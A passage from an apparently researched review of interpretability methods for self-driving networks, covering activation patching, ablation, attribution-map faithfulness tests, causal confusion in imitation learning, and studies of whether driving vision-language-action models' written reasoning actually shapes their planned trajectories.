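If the engineer retrains the lorry detector to ignore shadows, the first car stops braking for them, the second brakes half as hard and the third accelerates.

### Treating the network as a causal model

To find the causal pathways inside a network, researchers treat it as a causal model. Each activation is a variable computed from earlier ones by the network's formulas. Researchers can overwrite any variable and recompute the rest of the network. Experiments outside a computer rarely allow such precise changes.

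The simplest such intervention is ablation, which replaces an activation with a value that carries no information about the scene. The review *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (2024) lists options including zero, the average over many inputs, and random noise. Choosing this value raises the same difficulty as choosing a baseline for an attribution map, since zero may be ordinary for one unit and extreme for another.

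Activation patching instead copies an activation from one run into another. Suppose the network plans to brake at 3 metres per second squared in a scene with a shadow and not at all in the same scene without it. The engineer reruns the scene without the shadow, but gives the lorry unit the value it had when the shadow was there. If the planned braking is now 2.4, the unit has restored 80% of the effect:

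patch score = (patched output − output without shadow) / (output with shadow − output without shadow)

*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) notes that the score can also fall outside the range from 0 to 1 when patching overshoots or moves the output in the wrong direction. Patching can also be used to build an attribution map. *Inference Dynamics* (2026) describes a method that inserts the internal activations for one image patch into the network's run on a neutral image and measures the effect.

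Ablation tests whether a unit is necessary, and this kind of patching tests whether it is sufficient. A unit can be sufficient without being necessary. If the braking is max(h₁, h₂) and the shadow sets both units to 1, ablating either one leaves the braking unchanged, but patching either one into the shadow-free scene produces the full braking.

Causal abstraction tests a claim about what the activations represent. The engineer writes a simpler model of the decision, such as "if there is a stopped vehicle ahead, brake", and names the activations that are thought to represent "stopped vehicle". The engineer then swaps those activations between pairs of scenes and counts how often the network's output changes as the simpler model predicts.

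*Causal Analysis of Robot Foundation Models Enables Efficiency Gains* (2026) applies this approach to three models that control robot arms. Like Alpamayo 1, each combines a language model with a separate action decoder. In one comparison, the researchers took activations from a run with the instruction to pick up a banana. They then swapped the positions of the banana and an apple, and copied the activations into a run with the instruction to pick up the apple. The arm should go to the banana if the activations represent which object to fetch, or to the apple, which is now where the banana was, if they represent a location.

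The researchers made more than 775,000 patches. In the early and middle layers, activations at the word for the object determined which object the arm reached for. In later layers, activations at other positions in the text carried the object's location. The action decoder received this information through surprisingly few of its connections to the language model. In the model MolmoBot, patching one of 36 connections moved the arm's trajectory more than halfway towards the trajectory for the other object.

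They then tested this finding by training a version of MolmoBot with only that connection and its two neighbours. It succeeded in 46.7% of 3,000 trials, compared with 46.9% for the original. They also fine-tuned two versions with a single connection each. The one with the connection identified by patching succeeded in 44.5% of trials, while the one with a connection from a much earlier layer succeeded in 17.8%. Most claims about internal routes have weaker support than this. Still, training may have led the reduced models to send more information through their remaining connections, so the original may have used other connections as well.

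### A map that passes the test by another route

Zhang and McMillan used ablation to examine the insertion test, which restores an image's pixels in the order an attribution map ranks them. To test whether a map can score well without relying on the features behind the original prediction, they built an optimiser to search for such maps.

The optimiser adjusts five masks, which keep 10, 30, 50, 70 and 90% of the image. Each pixel of a mask has a value α between 0, which shows only a plain fill colour, and 1, which shows only the original pixel. For each mask, the optimiser minimises

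−(logit of the predicted class) + 0.1 × |Σα − intended number of visible pixels|

The first term rewards pixels that increase the network's confidence, and the second keeps the mask at its intended size. Each mask must contain the next smaller one, so their average gives a single ranking of the pixels. The formula does not use the network's activations on the original image.

To measure whether a map depends on the original computation, the researchers first ran the unaltered image and looked at the last block of channels before the final classification. They switched off the channel whose loss lowered the predicted class's probability most, then the next, until the probability had fallen to half or less. With those channels still off, they repeated the insertion test and calculated

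ρ = insertion score with the channels off / insertion score with all channels on

A high ρ means the map barely depends on the channels that supported the original prediction. The table gives averages over 3,000 photographs for each network.

| Method | Insertion, VGG16 (higher is better) | Deletion, VGG16 (lower is better) | ρ, VGG16 | ρ, ResNet50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unconstrained optimiser | 0.729 | 0.185 | 0.793 | 0.822 |
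| Grad-CAM | 0.453 | 0.102 | 0.388 | 0.433 |
| RISE | 0.431 | 0.103 | 0.357 | 0.382 |
| Extremal Perturbation | 0.473 | 0.130 | 0.368 | 0.408 |

For the eight established methods in the main comparison, ρ ranged from about 0.36 to 0.46. On VGG16, the optimiser's maps would still score roughly 0.58 with the supporting channels off, more than any established method scored with all channels on. Switching off the same number of random channels barely changed any method's score, so the number of channels switched off does not explain the drop.

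The researchers also gave the optimiser an all-black image and asked it to produce each of the other classes in turn. It succeeded for 92.8% to 100% of them, depending on the network. The fill in this test was equivalent to a mid-grey, so the shape of the mask alone could create a black and grey pattern that the network recognised as, for example, a bird.

Zhang and McMillan then added a constraint that blocks any optimisation step that would move an activation further from its value on the original image. With the strictest version, the success rate on black images fell to 0.1% or less, and ρ fell to 0.360 on VGG16 and 0.422 on ResNet50. The insertion score on VGG16 fell to 0.512, still above the best established method's 0.487. A map can therefore do well on the test without rerouting, but a good score alone does not show whether rerouting occurred.

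The problem does not always show up in ρ. A looser version of the constraint only stops activations from falling below their original values. On VGG16, its ρ was 0.424, close to that of established methods, yet it produced the requested class from a black image 95.2% of the time.

These results cast more doubt on the insertion test than on the established methods. The ablation cuts the full image's probability to about half, so a map that relies on the same channels as the full image should keep about half its score. The established methods kept slightly less than that. When the ablation cut the probability to a quarter instead, those methods kept 21 to 28% of their scores on VGG16, while the optimiser kept 73%. RISE and Grad-CAM do not optimise the insertion score, so they have less opportunity to exploit it. The concern is greater for newer explainers that developers train directly on insertion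 and deletion scores, such as Ra-NEM.

Zhang and McMillan note that every insertion step alters the network's internal state to some extent. They know of no threshold at which the change makes a map unfaithful, so ρ can be used to compare methods but not to certify that a method is faithful. They also note that ρ depends on the chosen layer, the order in which they removed channels, and the use of zeros, which can create states that no real image produces. They did not try activation patching.

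The test was also less informative for a vision transformer, the kind of network that driving VLAs use. The researchers removed image tokens instead of channels, and the unconstrained optimiser's ratio was 0.453, slightly below AttnLRP's 0.467. Only the black images and a comparison of activations revealed the rerouting. All the experiments used classifiers that assign one label to a photograph, and nobody knows how often a planner's attribution maps would fail this way.

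### SHAP scores for internal features

Researchers can also compute attribution scores for the network's internal features. Single units often respond to several unrelated things, so researchers commonly train a second network, called a sparse autoencoder, to express a layer's activations as a sum of a few features from a large dictionary. They hope that each feature has one recognisable meaning.

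Xie and Al-Moubayed (2026), in *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method*, compared SHAP scores with the effects of interventions in GPT-2 Small, an early language model. They trained a classifier to predict from the model's internal features whether a film review was positive, and used SHAP to score each feature's contribution to that prediction. They then increased each of 116 features inside GPT-2 Small and measured how much this changed the model's preference for "wonderful" over "awful" as the next word.

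The size of a feature's SHAP score had a rank correlation of only 0.256 with the size of its effect as measured by intervention when the classifier was linear, and 0.279 when it was a small neural network. The scores did not recover the direction of the effect (towards "wonderful" or "awful"), with correlations of −0.05 and −0.16, neither statistically distinguishable from zero. On the neural classifier, SHAP, Integrated Gradients and a version of gradient × input agreed with one another (0.42 to 0.80) much better than any of them agreed with the measured effects.

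In a second test, the researchers edited sentences so that they knew which features should matter. When they added a positive or negative clause to a neutral sentence, SHAP ranked a feature that had changed above one that had not 79% of the time. When they deleted a sentence's only emotional word, it did so 52% of the time, hardly better than chance. A similar weakness in a driving model would make it hard to explain why a car did not brake, because the cause may be a feature that failed to respond.

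The SHAP scores explained the classifier, whereas the interventions changed GPT-2 Small, which may choose its next word using other features. The study therefore does not show that SHAP misdescribed the classifier. The low correlations are evidence against treating an explanation of a classifier trained on a network's activations as an explanation of the network. The evidence is limited to one small model, one layer and one task, and none of the correlations persisted when the researchers repeated the test on random samples of 20 features.

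### Looking inside driving planners

In *Mechanistic Interpretability for End-to-End Self-Driving*, Gagvani, Namikas and colleagues (2026) trained sparse autoencoders on a planner that uses one front camera, the car's recent motion and the intended route. The planner proposes 50 trajectories for the next five seconds and picks the one it scores best.

The researchers used an image generator to edit recorded scenes, for example by turning a green light red or adding a stop sign or a pedestrian, and noted which internal features changed. They also increased each feature by hand and measured the effect on planned braking. If a feature that responds to a red light also helps cause the car to stop, increasing it should make the car brake. The direction matched in 61% of cases, compared with about 50% expected by chance, and the correlation between a feature's response to the edit and its effect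 on braking was 0.172.

Some features did control the planner reliably. Increasing one of them raised the planned braking in all 64 scenes where it was naturally most active. But because the overall correlation was weak, an engineer cannot assume that a feature that activates at a red light causes the car to stop. A more direct test would change the light from green to red in the image while holding the feature at its green-light value. If the planned stop disappeared, the feature would be part of the causal pathway from the red light to the planned stop.

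Gagvani and colleagues also fed the planner 9,000 images, each with three routes and two motion histories. About two-thirds of the variation in its internal features came from the route and past motion alone, and the image contributed the rest, partly in combination with them. The split depends on the routes and speeds they chose, but a heat map over the camera image leaves out a large influence on this planner. They tested only single plans from recorded scenes, so they could not see how changing a feature would affect the rest of a drive.

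Motzkus and Bernhard (2026), in *Driving the Wrong Way*, studied GTRS, a planner that gives each possible trajectory separate scores for criteria such as progress, collisions, staying on the road and obeying traffic lights. They considered it infeasible to remove each feature in turn and rerun the full network, so they first estimated each feature's effect by multiplying its gradient by its distance from its average value. They then measured the exact effects of the leading candidates by replacing them, one at a time, with their averages.

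The first step applies a form of gradient × input inside the network. As with the brake lights and the closing gap, it may give a score of zero to a feature that alone would make the car brake almost as hard, and that feature would then never reach the exact test.

The intervention showed that one feature, which responded to a vehicle close ahead, also influenced the score for obeying traffic lights. Motzkus and Bernhard suspect that the planner learned this because vehicles often stop ahead at red lights. The feature's label is also a guess, which they based partly on the scenes that activate it most.

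Setting three suspicious features to zero raised the planner's overall driving score from 0.496 to 0.593. The planner stayed on the road more often, although it made less progress. This is good evidence that the features affected the driving. However, inserting the autoencoder had already lowered the score from 0.524 to 0.496, so the features describe a slightly altered planner rather than the one that would be in the car.

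### When an internal test gives the wrong answer

Internal interventions have weaknesses similar to those of attribution maps. Some networks contain backup components that stay inactive until another component fails. If the engineer ablates the lorry unit and the car still brakes, the unit may have had no part in the original decision, or a backup may have replaced it. To distinguish the two cases, the engineer has to check whether the activity of other units changed after the ablation.

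A patch can also create an internal state that no real scene would produce. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) prove this with simple geometry in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*. Suppose two activations (a, b) always lie within a circle of radius 1 around (0, 0), and the states (1, 0) and (0, 1) both occur naturally. If the experimenter takes a from the first and b from the second, the result is (1, 1), which is √2 from the center and therefore outside the circle.

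Such a state can activate a pathway that the network never uses on the road. For example, a later unit might compute ReLU(a + b − 1.5). Within the circle, a + b is at most about 1.41, so the unit always outputs 0. At (1, 1) it outputs 0.5. If that output leads to braking, the experimenter will conclude that the patched activation carries the braking signal, even though the patch created that signal.

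Grant and colleagues found that three common interventions, including sparse autoencoders, moved activations away from their natural range. They stress that this is often harmless, for example when later layers ignore the difference. They also trained one method to keep patched activations closer to natural ones, without losing accuracy on a 7-billion-parameter language model, but call this only a first step.

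In *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) identified a subtler error. Researchers often patch a direction in activation space, which is a weighted combination of many units, because networks seem to store information that way. Suppose a layer has two activations, u and w. The first, u, is 1 when there is a shadow and 0 otherwise, but no later layer uses it. Later layers use w to control braking, but w is 0 with or without a shadow.

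| | u | w |
|---|---|---|
| Scene with shadow | 1 | 0 |
| Scene without shadow | 0 | 0 |
| Scene without shadow, patched along the diagonal | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Neither activation passes information about the shadow to the brakes. But if the experimenter patches along the diagonal direction, halfway between u and w, the difference in u also changes w. This raises w to 0.5 and the car brakes, as if the diagonal direction represented the shadow. Patching u and w separately reveals the error, because neither patch makes the car brake.

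Methods that search for the direction that changes the output most can easily find such a combination, much as Zhang and McMillan's optimiser found pixels that raised the insertion score by another route. Makelov and colleagues found examples in language models that were recalling facts or working out which name completes a sentence. They do not reject patching, and in one case they show that other evidence about the network confirmed the direction they had found.

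Causal abstraction has a related problem. Sutter and others, cited by Grant and colleagues, argue that under certain assumptions, any simple model can be matched to any network if the rule for translating between them is flexible enough. A match is informative only if researchers limit that rule in advance, for example to single units or linear directions.

Computing time is another limit. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (2026) points out that patching requires a separate full forward pass for every layer and position. The language decoder of Alpamayo 1 has 36 layers, and the camera images take up 2,560 positions, so one scene requires 92,160 patches. Even at 29 milliseconds each, they would take about 45 minutes. Testing every pair to find routes that can substitute for each other would take nearly four years. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Jack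 Lindsey (December 2026) wrote that a complete account of a model's mechanisms had proven difficult, and that the interpretability team at the AI company Anthropic was shifting its focus to safety work that could produce benefits within 18 months.

An engineer can investigate one fault without a complete account. To test whether a lorry unit makes the car brake for shadows, the engineer can patch the unit's value from the scene with the shadow into the scene without it, then do the reverse. *From Approximation to Emergence* recommends combining patches with ablation, repeating them on examples not used to form the hypothesis, and patching unrelated activations as a control. Testing 20 other bridges with five runs each takes 100 forward passes, or about three seconds of computing, once the engineer has found the unit and prepared the edited scenes.

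## Do attributions hold up on driving models?

Researchers have drawn attribution maps for driving networks since at least 2017, but they have mostly tested them on networks that classify photographs. The few driving studies that intervened nearly always changed the input, for instance by covering part of the camera image or deleting a nearby vehicle. In October 2026, Gagvani and colleagues used sparse autoencoders to change features inside a planner, which they believed was the first use of this technique in end-to-end driving.

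### The first maps of steering networks

PilotNet, an early driving network from NVIDIA, learned to steer by imitating human drivers. It takes one image from a front camera and outputs 1/r, where r is the radius of the turn. Bojarski, Choromanski and colleagues (2017), in *Explaining How a Deep Neural Network Trained with End-to-End Learning*, computed attribution maps for it from activations alone. They averaged the activations in each of its five convolutional layers, which gave one grid per layer. Starting at the top, they enlarged the grid to the size of the one below, multiplied the two, and repeated this with the result until they reached the image. The method was fast enough to run on the test car's computer, and a screen in the car showed the maps.

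The maps highlighted lane markings and the lower edges of cars. On roads without markings, they highlighted parked cars or the grass at the roadside. To test whether these regions controlled the steering, the researchers shifted them sideways in 200 images and left everything else in place. The steering typically changed almost as much as when they shifted the whole image, and much less when they shifted only the background.

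This is good evidence that PilotNet steered by things near the highlighted pixels, but weaker evidence that the maps themselves are accurate. The researchers widened the highlighted regions by 30 pixels before moving them, so they moved much more of the image than the maps had marked. They also didn't run the same test with an edge detector, which would have marked lane lines and cars too. And the maps leave out the three layers that turn the convolutional activations into a steering command, so replacing the weights in those layers with random numbers would not change any map. The maps show where the network reacts, but not whether the reaction steers the car left, right or not at all.

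The steering network in Kim and Canny (2017), *Interpretable Learning for Self-Driving Cars by Visualizing Causal Attention*, gives each of 200 image regions an attention weight, which scales what the region contributes to later layers. Kim and Canny grouped the attended areas into blobs, blacked out one blob at a time and reran the network. Steering did not become less accurate for 62% of the blobs on one dataset and 58% on another, so they removed those blobs from the attention map. They suggest that attention has to select everything that might matter, such as bushes where road signs often stand, before later layers determine whether it does.

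Some of the discarded blobs may have affected the network's steering. If the network can follow either the left or the right lane marking, covering one of them changes little, so the filter could discard both. The filter also measures accuracy against the human driver's steering. If a blob pulled the car the wrong way, covering it would make the steering more accurate, and the filter would remove it from the map, even though an engineer looking for faults would most want to see it.

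Attention maps of later driving networks were often harder to read. *Attentional Bottleneck* (2020) calls those from ChauffeurNet, a Waymo driving network, "vague and verbose". Porres, Xiao and colleagues (2024), in *Guiding Attention in End-to-End Driving Models*, report that people could not interpret the maps from CIL++, a three-camera network, even when it drove perfectly. They added a training penalty that pushed the attention in its last transformer layer towards vehicles, pedestrians, signs, lane markings and road borders. The maps became readable, and the network drove better in a simulator, especially when it had little training data. But the maps look sensible because the penalty trained the network to produce such maps. By the last layer, the network has also mixed information between image regions several times, so attention at a pedestrian's position may pass on information from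 elsewhere in the image.

A sensible map does not guarantee good driving either. *Saliency-Guided Domain Adaptation for Left-Hand Driving in Autonomous Steering* (2025) compares Integrated Gradients maps of steering networks trained in different ways for driving on the left. One network's map suggested that it had adapted well to left-hand traffic, but it steered poorly. The map may have been faithful, since a network can use the right parts of the image and still compute the wrong steering angle.

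### Braking because the brake light is on

A network that learns by imitation learns to use whatever predicts the human driver's actions, including the effects of those actions. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) gives the example of a camera that sees both the road and the dashboard, where a light comes on whenever the driver brakes. The network learns to brake when the light is on. When it drives by itself, it does not brake for a pedestrian, because the light is still off.

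Ordinary tests would hardly reveal the fault. Suppose a ten-minute recording has ten frames a second, the driver brakes 30 times, and the light turns on and off one frame after the driver presses and releases the pedal. The rule "brake if the light is on" is then wrong only in the first frame of each braking and the first frame after it. That makes 60 errors in 6,000 frames, so the rule is 99% accurate, but a car that followed it would never start to brake.

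The dashboard is a thought experiment, but de Haan and colleagues measured the same effect in video games. When they displayed the previous action on the screen in *Pong*, the network predicted the expert's moves better but played worse. They also cite other researchers' results from a driving simulator, where a network that received the car's past path predicted the expert's actions better than one without it, but averaged 6.49 collisions instead of 3.38. The number of collisions varied widely, with standard deviations of 5.72 and 2.55.

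In a recorded frame where the human is braking for a pedestrian, a faithful map of the confused network would highlight the dashboard light and not the pedestrian. An engineer who knows about causal confusion would recognise the fault at once. Another engineer might assume that the network was detecting whether the brakes were on, or dismiss a small bright spot at the edge of the image as noise. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues similarly found that attribution maps did little to reveal planted shortcuts to people who did not already suspect them.

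The engineer also has to look at the right frame. In the scene where the car fails to brake, the light is off, so covering it doesn't change the network's output. Neither does covering the pedestrian, whom the network ignores. A faithful occlusion map is therefore blank in the scene a crash investigator would examine. The investigator could find the fault by editing the image to turn the light on and rerunning the network, but would have to suspect the light first.

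de Haan and colleagues propose a remedy that does not depend on anyone's suspicion. They train one network that can work with any subset of its input variables, then let it drive with different subsets, or ask an expert what to do in the situations it reaches, and keep the subset that works best. *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) objects that they demonstrated this only in simplified environments to which they had added the misleading information themselves.

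Other forms of causal confusion would be even harder to see on a heat map. In the "inertia problem", a network that receives the car's speed learns that a stopped car stays stopped. The speed is not part of the image, so a heat map of the image cannot show it. In the "copycat problem", a network that receives past frames learns to repeat its previous action, which it can infer from how the surroundings moved between frames. A faithful map might then highlight lane markings and other vehicles, just as it would for a network that drove well.

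Researchers disagree about the cause of these failures. *Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation* (2026) cites one earlier work that instead blamed feedback, in which a network's own actions lead it into situations the training data did not cover. The 2026 paper concludes that the problem remains unsolved under either name, and that most fixes have worked for only one form of it.

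### Do traffic predictors use other road users?

Trajectory predictors forecast where vehicles and pedestrians will go. Their inputs usually represent each road user separately, so researchers can remove one without leaving a hole in an image. In *You Mostly Walk Alone*, Makansi, von Kügelgen and colleagues (2021) computed Shapley values for three kinds of predictor. They explained the size of the prediction error rather than the prediction itself, so a neighbouring road user got a high score if including it made the forecast more accurate. For each forecast, they took the most helpful neighbour's score, and they averaged these scores over the dataset.

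On two pedestrian datasets and nuScenes, a common driving dataset, this average was close to zero. Random road users inserted from other moments or scenes scored about the same as the real neighbours. The predictors relied almost entirely on the past path of the person or vehicle whose movement they were forecasting. On recordings of basketball games, though, the same kinds of predictor did use the other players, so they could learn interactions where these mattered more.

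*Super Agents and Confounders* (Jost, Paparusso and colleagues, 2026) repeated the analysis with newer predictors and partly corrected the result. The table shows how much the average error of the best forecast rises when the predictor receives no information about neighbours.

| Predictor | Data | Rise in error without neighbours | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trajectron++ | nuScenes | 0% | Makansi and colleagues |
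| Trajectron++ | Basketball | 36% | Makansi and colleagues |
| QEANet | nuScenes | 6% | Jost and colleagues |
| LAformer | nuScenes | 8% | Jost and colleagues |
| EDA | Waymo | 25% | Jost and colleagues |
| MTR | Waymo | 28% | Jost and colleagues |

On nuScenes, neighbours still help little on average, but Jost and colleagues found that this is because large helpful and harmful effects mostly cancel out. When they gave QEANet only the neighbours with helpful Shapley values, its error fell by 9%. This figure overstates the benefit, because they needed the true path to choose those neighbours, and selecting whatever happened to help will lower the error even if the effects are partly random.

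More worryingly, they found that retraining QEANet changed which neighbours helped it. The scores were consistent within a single trained network, but those from five networks that differed only in their random starting point agreed little more than they would by chance. For MTR, they also compared the scores with people's judgements of which road users were relevant. Those judged relevant were only slightly more likely to help, and removing those judged irrelevant still changed the error by 12.7% on average.

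Makansi and colleagues and Jost and colleagues scored each neighbour by its effect on the forecast's accuracy, so a neighbour that changed the forecast without making it better or worse would score zero. Their scores can show whether a predictor benefits from its surroundings, but an investigator who wants to know what produced a particular forecast has to attribute the forecast itself, not its accuracy.

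### Tests on road images

Zhu, Wulff and colleagues (2024), in *Noise-Free Explanation for Driving Action Prediction*, ran deletion tests on a vision transformer that predicts from one road image which of four actions are possible: moving forward, slowing down, turning left and turning right. Their method, SNNA, combines the network's attention weights with gradients and with the size of the signals the attention passes on. It averages the gradients over five noisy copies of the image, so it needs far fewer passes than RISE.

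For 1,000 images, they removed up to 20% of the input in order of attribution score and added up the network's accuracy across the steps. A low total means the removed parts mattered. They removed parts in three ways: by painting over pixels with the image's average colour, by setting image tokens to zero, and by blocking attention to those tokens.

| Method | Pixels painted over | Tokens set to zero | Attention blocked |
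|---|---|---|---|
| Raw attention | 673.0 | 681.0 | 711.1 |
| Attention × gradient | 669.8 | 666.0 | 672.6 |
| Attention × signal size | 661.2 | 658.4 | 652.8 |
| Attention and gradients, all layers | 654.5 | 652.6 | 653.2 |
| The same, with Integrated Gradients | 651.7 | 653.1 | 656.4 |
| SNNA | 644.5 | 643.0 | 649.7 |

SNNA came first each time, including on a second measure based on the logarithm of the accuracy. But the differences are small. With painted pixels, its total was only 4% below raw attention's, and a different method came second under each kind of removal. The comparison doesn't include a random ranking of the pixels, so it is unclear how much better than chance any of the methods are. Zhu and colleagues leave open whether the highlighted pixels are faithful to the network's decision.

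Cars use object detectors to find other vehicles. In *Human Attention-Guided Explainable Artificial Intelligence for Computer Vision Models*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2023) tracked people's eyes while they searched road scenes for vehicles, then used deletion and insertion tests to compare the resulting maps with gradient-based maps of two detectors. The maps of where people had looked generally scored as more faithful, although they contained no information about either detector. The gradient maps may have been poor, but the tests may also give high scores to any map that covers the vehicles, whatever the detector relies on.

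Some recent scores do not test faithfulness. Hosseini Azad, Baradaran Shokouhi and colleagues (2026), in *An End-to-End Decision-Aware Multi-Scale Attention-Based Model*, propose a "Joint F1 score" for networks that output an action and a reason. The score gives credit when both match the labels people assigned to the image. A network that brakes because of the car ahead but outputs the red light as its reason can therefore get full credit if the light is red.

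### Removing the pedestrian

The largest intervention on complete driving models so far tests the models rather than their explanations. Yang, Huang and colleagues (*Beyond the Leaderboard*, 2026) edited the pedestrian out of 246 real scenes that had one near the car's path. They ran six publicly released models, including the driving VLA Alpamayo-1.5, on both versions of each scene. An independent detector found the pedestrian in every original image but in only 8.5% of the edited ones.

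They ran each scene at the recorded speed and again with the speed input set to 4 and 8 metres per second, which gave 4,428 pairs of plans. In 787 pairs, the plan made without the pedestrian came within a metre of where the pedestrian later walked. In only 15 of these (1.9%), the plan made with the pedestrian differed by at least half a metre on average and left at least half a metre more clearance. Half a metre is a small shift, since braking at only 0.5 metres per second squared over the 2.5 seconds of the plan would move it that far on average.

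Many of these inputs were artificial because they paired higher speeds with images recorded mostly from stationary cars. But at the recorded speeds alone, the rate was also one in 53. The researchers also examined each plan on its own, so a reaction that came a moment later would not have counted.

For every model, darkening the image to imitate night changed the plans more, on average, than removing the pedestrian did. Yang, Huang and colleagues regard this as a reaction to something irrelevant, which is only partly fair because a careful driver might slow down in the dark. Models whose plans barely change when a pedestrian in their path disappears are harder to defend.

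These results call for care in reading heat maps, because software usually stretches the scores so that the highest one gets the brightest colour. If nothing else in the image matters more, a pedestrian whose removal moves the plan by 3 centimetres appears as bright as one whose removal moves it by 3 metres. An engineer should therefore look at the change in the plan, in metres, next to the map. The edited scenes would also make a good test of attribution methods, because the effect of the pedestrian on each plan is known.

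### A claim about road edges

Patapati, Srinivasan and Ambati (2025), in *Vision-Language Fusion for Real-Time Autonomous Driving*, write that Grad-CAM sometimes highlights road edges "the policy never used". They did not test this themselves but cite the survey by Atakishiyev and colleagues, so readers can't tell from the citation which network was examined, how many images were used, or how anyone established that the edges played no part. They also attribute the problem to "driving detectors", which find objects and have no driving policy.

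The claim is plausible, given how Grad-CAM works and how many of Kim and Canny's attention blobs had no measurable effect. But it has no identifiable experiment behind it, so it should not be cited as a finding. It would be easy to test by shifting or covering the road edge and checking whether the steering changes. When Bojarski and colleagues shifted highlighted regions, which often included road edges, PilotNet's steering changed.

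### Why driving is harder than classifying photographs

Most attribution methods come from classification, as *Generalizability Analysis of Graph-based Trajectory Predictor with Vectorized Representation* (2022) points out before adapting Integrated Gradients to trajectories. A class score has a natural direction, since features count either for the class or against it, but a steering command can go either way from zero. Suppose a car is driving straight because the left lane marking pushes its steering 0.02 to the right and the right marking pushes it 0.02 to the left. The output and the sum of the attribution scores are both zero, although both markings matter. Grad-CAM discards negative values, so it might show only one marking, and which one would depend on whether the programmers had chosen left or right as positive. Newer networks, including the later version of PilotNet in *The NVIDIA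 PilotNet Experiments* (2020), output whole trajectories, so someone also has to choose which part of the trajectory to explain.

When a car has several cameras, the same lorry may appear in two images, and covering it in one may not change the network's output because it is still visible in the other. Yang, Huang and colleagues edited only the front camera's image, so for models with several cameras they left out every scene in which another camera also showed the pedestrian. For a model that used laser data, they also deleted the pedestrian's laser points.

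Memory causes a similar problem over time. Suppose a child runs behind a parked van and the car slows down because the network remembers the child from an earlier frame. A map of the current image can highlight the van but not the child. Kim and Canny's steering network carries memory from frame to frame, and Alpamayo 1 receives the last four frames from every camera. If the engineer removes the child from the earlier frames, the edits have to be consistent from one frame to the next, or the child will seem to flicker.

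Finally, unlike a classifier's answer, a car's steering changes the next images the network receives. If a shadow turns the car by half a degree at 30 metres per second, the car drifts sideways by 26 centimetres a second, or about a metre in four seconds. The shadow hardly matters if the network corrects the drift, but otherwise the car leaves its lane. An attribution map for the first frame would be the same in both cases.

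## Does a driving model's written reasoning explain what it does?

Attribution maps have to be computed with a separate procedure, but a driving VLA produces its own account in words. If Alpamayo 1 writes "nudge left due to the stopped truck" and the car then moves left, a passenger will naturally assume the truck is the reason. The passenger could be right even if the trajectory did not depend on the sentence, just as someone in the back seat can correctly guess why a driver swerved. But in that case the sentence could also be wrong without affecting the driving.

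### How text can come first and still be idle

A driving VLA first generates text from the scene, and then a trajectory from the scene and the text together:

p(text | scene) × p(trajectory | text, scene)

The scene appears in both factors, so the model can ignore the text and still have everything it needs to plan the trajectory.

Training may not settle whether it uses the text. Suppose that in every training scene where the vehicle ahead brakes, the text reads "slow for the lead vehicle" and the human driver brakes at 3 metres per second squared. In all other scenes, none of this happens. Let s be 1 if the images show brake lights and t be 1 if the text mentions slowing, and let the model plan

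braking = a × s + b × t

Any weights a (on the images) and b (on the text) that add up to 3 fit the recordings perfectly. The text has no effect on braking if a = 3 and b = 0, but it fully determines braking if a = 0 and b = 3. Both models write the same sentences, brake in the same scenes and get the same test scores, so someone has to change the text while keeping the images the same to tell them apart.

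Written reasoning also leaves most of a trajectory unspecified. *Beyond Textual Chain-of-Thought*, a survey by NVIDIA researchers (Tang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), points out that a rubbish bin and a stalled car differ greatly in language, although a driver avoids both in the same way. Conversely, "slow for the lead vehicle" fits both gentle braking and an emergency stop, so the action decoder needs the images or the past motion to choose between them.

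### Training a model without its reasoning

In *More Than Meets the Eye?*, Song, Huai and colleagues (2025) trained versions of a driving model with different inputs and outputs left out. Their dataset, DriveMind, contains about 50,000 moments from recorded drives. Each moment comes with camera images, a reasoning text, and a written summary of the car's current motion, past path and route. OpenAI's language model GPT-4.1 wrote the reasoning after receiving the path the human driver went on to take.

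The researchers fine-tuned Qwen2.5-VL, a general vision-language model with 7 billion parameters, and tested each version on 2,800 scenes. In the table, the open-loop score compares the plan with the human driver's path, and the closed-loop score comes from a simulation in which the car follows its own plans. All results cover three seconds of driving.

| Version | Open-loop score | Closed-loop score | Collisions |
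|---|---|---|---|
| Everything included | 92.56 | 92.38 | 2.15% |
| No reasoning | 92.58 | 92.60 | 2.55% |
| No reasoning, no images | 92.92 | 92.54 | 2.45% |
| Reasoning, but no past path | 82.82 | 87.93 | 5.09% |
| Reasoning, but no past path or current motion | 57.70 | 81.32 | 5.27% |
| Reasoning, but no motion or route information | 54.56 | 79.19 | 6.58% |

Leaving out the reasoning hardly changed the scores, but leaving out the motion and route information lowered the open-loop score by 38 points. Song and colleagues propose that training produces the reasoning as a by-product and that the plan does not depend on it. They call this the Reasoning-Planning Decoupling Hypothesis.

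The comparison alone cannot establish this, because each row describes a separately trained network. A network trained without text has to learn to plan from its other inputs, and its success shows that the task doesn't require text. A network trained with text might still use it. ROAR, the test that retrains image classifiers after removing pixels, has the same weakness.

In another experiment, Song and colleagues took one trained model and, without changing its weights, replaced the driving decision in its reasoning with an incompatible one from another scene. The model then generated a trajectory from the altered text. It scored 92.39 and 92.17, almost the same as with its own text. Different trajectories can get similar scores, but a model that followed these wrong decisions should have scored noticeably worse.

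The same model scored 92.36 and 92.27 when the researchers replaced its camera images with a contradictory scene. It was planning almost entirely from the car's motion and route. When they mirrored the car's past path, turning a drift to the left into a drift to the right, the planned manoeuvre changed sides. In every sample they inspected, the text still described the correct manoeuvre for the images.

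A planner without images cannot detect a red light, yet it did as well as the full model. This benchmark therefore seems to reward mainly continuing as before, which reasoning can do little to improve. The results are strong evidence that the written reasoning played no part in these models' planning, but weaker evidence about models trained and tested on scenes where a car's past path poorly predicts what it should do next.

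### Rewriting the reasoning of a fixed model

For *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals* (October 2026), researchers at KAIST, a South Korean university, edited the written reasoning of four released models: AutoVLA, ORION, Alpamayo-R1 and Alpamayo-1.5. They rejected OmniDrive because its planning component never receives the reasoning.

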